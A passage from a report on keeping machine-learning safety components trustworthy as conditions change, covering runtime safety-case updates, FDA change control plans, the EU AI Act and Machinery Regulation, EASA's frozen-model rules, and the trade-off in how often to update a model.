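In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) tested a leading indicator on a simulated car that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. Before deployment, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%). During operation, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the detector missed too large a share of the nearby cones in an image. Confidence in the claim about the detector rose gradually while there were no violations and fell immediately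 when one occurred.

They chose this rule because an ordinary average reacts slowly. If the detector missed ten more cones in a row, a standard estimate based on all the counts would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%, although ten consecutive misses might mean that the car has met a new kind of cone. The rule reacts faster, but the confidence it produces is no longer an exact probability. The test also used the true position of every cone from the simulator, information that a car on a real road would not have.

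An updated safety case can also distinguish a weakened safety argument from a dangerous system. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a distribution shift does not make operation unsafe but invalidates the data used to set a monitor's alarm threshold. Engineers would then need to recalibrate the monitor, and might restrict operation until then. *CUBICS* (2026) describes two remaining difficulties. Most monitors report only whether a limit has been crossed, which is not enough to calculate a failure probability. It may also be unclear which scenario the system was in, for example when drizzle is turning to rain.

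Companies already use parts of this approach. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of how several companies test automated driving, found that they decide on releases by combining test results, requirements and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. It recommends adding failures, human interventions and newly encountered situations to the list of scenarios and the regression tests.

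Continuous updating resolves the objection only for hazards that someone notices in time. As Dietterich points out, no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty, so the first sign of a missing scenario may be an injury. A company whose delivery robot moves at walking pace might reasonably accept a few minor collisions before adding the scenario to its list. But an airliner's first failure could kill hundreds of people, so a promise to update the list afterwards cannot make up for weak evidence before the first flight.

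## Approving systems that will change: medical devices, machinery and aircraft

Regulators traditionally approve a product as it is on the day of the decision. A learned component complicates this because its manufacturer may want to retrain it, and because its surroundings may change even if it is never retrained. Regulators of medical devices, machinery and aircraft have each dealt with this problem in a different way.

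### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers generally must submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly modify a medical device. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains the exception, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

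The FDA (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same change.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass mark set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all of them, and how the protocol controls the risks.

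### An ultrasound system that guides its user

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without ultrasound expertise take images of the heart. A nurse holds the probe against the patient's chest, and the software recommends how to move it and estimates image quality. The FDA noted in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

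In a hypothetical plan for such a system, the description of modifications lists one change, which is retraining the software on more images so that it works better for patients with a high body weight. The device's purpose and users stay the same.

The protocol requires new images from several hospitals and a test on patients whose images were not used in training. Suppose the current version produces usable images for 92% of patients, and the protocol requires evidence that the new version is at most 2 percentage points worse. The manufacturer tests each version on 400 patients, and the new one succeeds for 93%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from −2.6 to +4.6 points. The new version fails the test even though it scored higher, because the interval includes losses of more than 2 points. With 1,000 patients per version and the same percentages, the interval runs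 from −1.3 to +3.3 points, and the new version passes. The protocol has to fix the number of patients beforehand, because otherwise the manufacturer could keep adding patients until a version passed.

The protocol also requires a separate result for each weight group, since a better average could hide worse performance for lighter patients. If the new version fails, the manufacturer keeps the old one in use. If it passes, the manufacturer tells users what has changed, installs it at a few hospitals first and keeps the old version available.

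The impact assessment weighs the benefit of fewer failed scans against the risk that the software accepts a poor image and a cardiologist misses a disease. If the plan also allowed the manufacturer to add a new type of probe, the assessment would have to cover a device with both changes, because changes that work separately might fail together.

Some changes would still need a new submission. For example, guiding lung scans or adding an automatic diagnosis would give the device a new purpose, and relaxing the 2-point limit would change the plan that the FDA approved.

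A plan covers changes that the manufacturer intends to make, so it only sometimes helps when the surroundings change unexpectedly. If hospitals start to see many patients with a condition that was rare in the training data, someone has to notice that the software does worse on them. The manufacturer can then use the plan only if it includes retraining for such patients.

### Does anyone measure performance in use?

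On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency considers systematic monitoring increasingly relevant. The questions covered performance measures, data sources, how people interact with the devices, and which events should trigger a response, according to In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The request followed up a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers.

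Comments closed on 1 December 2025. A request for comment creates no new duties, and the FDA does not appear to have issued guidance based on the answers by early December 2026. The FDA had already authorised hundreds of these devices when it asked how to monitor them, which suggests that no method had become standard.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public approval documents of 692 devices. Only 9.0% contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Manufacturers may monitor devices without describing it in these documents, so the share of devices monitored could be higher.

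Some hospitals also check models themselves. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. Many of these models predict outcomes from patient records and don't control equipment, and a single evaluation can't detect later drift.

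Monitoring problems also occur outside medicine. Tesla could not consistently identify its cars' crashes in poor visibility, although a crash is much easier to recognise than a slightly worse ultrasound image.

### The AI Act's duties after sale

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the whole life of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply. The company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has four duties that bear directly on distribution shift:

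- It must manage risks throughout the system's life and use what it learns after sale to update its assessment.
- It must design the system to perform consistently throughout its life and to withstand errors and faults, for example with a backup.
- If the system keeps learning after sale, it must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.
- It must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities.

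The third duty concerns feedback loops. Suppose ultrasound software rejects many usable images of heavier patients and later retrains on the images it accepted. Those patients are then even rarer in its training data, so the next version may reject more of them. This duty does not cover a steering model whose small errors carry a car into unfamiliar positions if the model no longer learns. The general duty of robustness would have to cover that case.

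The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Depending on the product, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or may need a notified body, an independent organisation, to do it.

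None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Where the learned safety component is used | Main source of the AI requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic and electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
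| Medical devices that need outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | by 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aircraft | aviation rules that take the AI Act into account | when the EU adopts those rules |

The details may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law, such as the law on medical devices, protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's duties. The European Union also dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring after sale. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first group of systems has to comply. Providers can adapt their monitoring plans to their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare companies' monitoring.

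### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers products from saws to warehouse robots, applies from 20 January 2027, a date the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Manufacturers must assess foreseeable hazards from a machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" (the Regulation, quoted by IBF Solutions). If a robot adjusts its stopping distance as it learns, the manufacturer has to consider the distances it might learn later as well as the one it has when sold.

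The Regulation requires the control system of such a machine to keep it within its defined task and area of movement. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. An investigator can then reconstruct why a robot failed to stop, even if the robot has since learned to behave differently.

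A safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning also needs an independent conformity assessment. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an industrial algorithm that continuously updates itself. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a model that stopped learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and its complexity is the same whether or not training continues. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need independent assessment.

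The wording on foreseeable hazards fits the narrower reading better, since it refers to how the machine's behaviour evolves during its lifecycle. Intertek also sells assessments, so it benefits from the broader reading. But its argument has some merit, because a frozen camera model can miss a worker in an unfamiliar uniform just as one that keeps learning can. The choice of reading also determines which machines fall under the coming AI requirements, since the AI Act treats a safety component in a product as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment.

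Before the Digital Omnibus, such machines would have come directly under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now the Machinery Regulation is the main framework, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The Commission must add AI requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, robustness, monitoring and incident reports. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks in the meantime using current technical standards and scientific knowledge.

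Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving workers in "a two-year limbo". The objection is strongest for monitoring after sale. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess lifecycle hazards from January 2027, but they will not have to collect performance data systematically until the new requirements apply. The postponement accounts for one year of the delay, because the original AI Act would not have applied to machinery until August 2027.

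The article also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. Under the 2026 text, AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance has no "safety function", but any component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component. A robot's route planner could therefore qualify even if its manufacturer describes it purely as a way to save time.

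### Frozen models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the most cautious position. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal does not permit "continuous or online learning during operations" in certified environments. Developers must retrain models on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process. Operators must watch for falling performance and new risks.

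A frozen model in this sense can therefore change between versions, but it cannot learn in flight. EASA described this as its position "at this stage", so it may allow more later.

These are still proposals. The 2025 document sets out general specifications and covers models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which, according to Unmanned Airspace, is meant to connect the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has since consulted on technical guidance for reinforcement learning and for systems that operate with no person present, with comments due by 12 August.

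EASA also limits how much can depend on a model. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. In guidance from 2024, EASA wrote that it would initially accept models trained on labelled data only if no item in the learned part of the system was at level A or B. It cited limited operational experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. This limit helps protect passengers from any errors a model already has when it is frozen.

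Manufacturers also need a detailed standard to work to. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on AI since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the committee's draft standard until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The committee seems to have missed that date, since an August 2026 paper on estimating a helicopter's weight, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), still cites the 2025 consultation draft. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a way to comply with the coming rules.

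The draft describes development in two stages. Engineers first train and verify a model on ordinary computers, then build a version for the aircraft's hardware and show that it performs the same calculations. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that the description passed from the first stage to the second contains no learning rate or loss function. The aircraft receives the trained model without the settings engineers would need to continue training it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027, to identify what the standard lacks for that method.

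### Four regulatory questions compared

The table compares the four systems. The AI Act column describes a high-risk system once the postponed duties apply, and the EASA column combines EASA's proposal with existing aviation law.

| | FDA | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the model change in use? | yes, within an authorised plan | yes, within limits documented beforehand | yes, if the manufacturer has assessed the foreseeable changes | no, only through new versions |
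| Who approves a change? | the FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change | the provider or a notified body, before sale and after a substantial modification | a notified body assesses self-evolving safety components before sale | the manufacturer or the authority, depending on the change |
| What must someone monitor? | reportable injuries and malfunctions, plus whatever the plan includes | performance and compliance throughout the system's life | records of safety decisions now, with broader monitoring by August 2028 | performance indicators, deviations and new risks |
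| What triggers withdrawal? | a probable serious danger to health lets the FDA order a recall | failure to meet the requirements, or a risk that the provider cannot correct | failure to meet the requirements, or a serious risk | an unsafe condition, which can lead to restrictions or grounding |

None of these laws sets a numerical loss of accuracy at which a company must switch off a model. A general law could hardly set one, because a drop of 2 percentage points might be harmless in one device and deadly in another. Without such a threshold, withdrawal usually depends on evidence of danger, which slow drift may not produce until someone is hurt. A manufacturer can solve this problem by putting its own threshold in its plan, and a regulator can refuse a plan that lacks one.

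### Freezing a model or letting it change

The best argument for freezing a model is that the version in use is the one that was tested, so the earlier evidence still applies. After an accident, investigators can run the exact version that was on board. If models learned in service, each vehicle might learn something different. Even updates that engineers test can introduce new faults, as Waymo's did in its cars' handling of school buses.

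But freezing a model does not keep its risk constant. Ageing gas sensors and the French lockdown both made unchanged models much less accurate. If approving a new version takes a year, the approval process can prolong the danger by keeping an outdated model in service.

A simple calculation shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose the surroundings drift steadily, so that a model t months old causes d × t extra failures a month. Over an interval of T months between updates, this averages dT/2 a month. Suppose also that each update causes r failures on average through new faults, which adds r/T a month. The total is

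extra failures per month = dT/2 + r/T

This is lowest when T = √(2r/d). If d = 2 and each update has a 5% chance of a fault that causes 180 failures, then r = 9 and the best interval is three months.

| Months between updates | Failures from drift | Failures from updates | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |

If better testing and staged releases reduce r to 1, the best interval falls to one month and the total to 2. Safer updating therefore makes frequent updating worthwhile, which is the case for approving a good protocol in advance. When there is little drift and a faulty update could bring down an aircraft, the best interval is very long. EASA's position makes sense for a model that estimates an aircraft's weight from physical measurements, because the physics does not change. It is harder to defend for a camera that recognises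 vehicles at airports, unless new versions can be approved quickly.

The formula also requires knowing d, which companies can measure only by monitoring. A company that does not monitor a frozen model may wrongly conclude that there is no drift because it has no evidence of any.

The EU's transitional rules give some providers another reason not to update. If a provider sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy an ultrasound system in 2033 whose model dates from early 2028. The device would still have to meet medical device law, but the AI Act's duty to monitor its performance would not apply. A competitor that redesigned its model in 2029 to suit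 new patients and probes would have to meet all the new duties.
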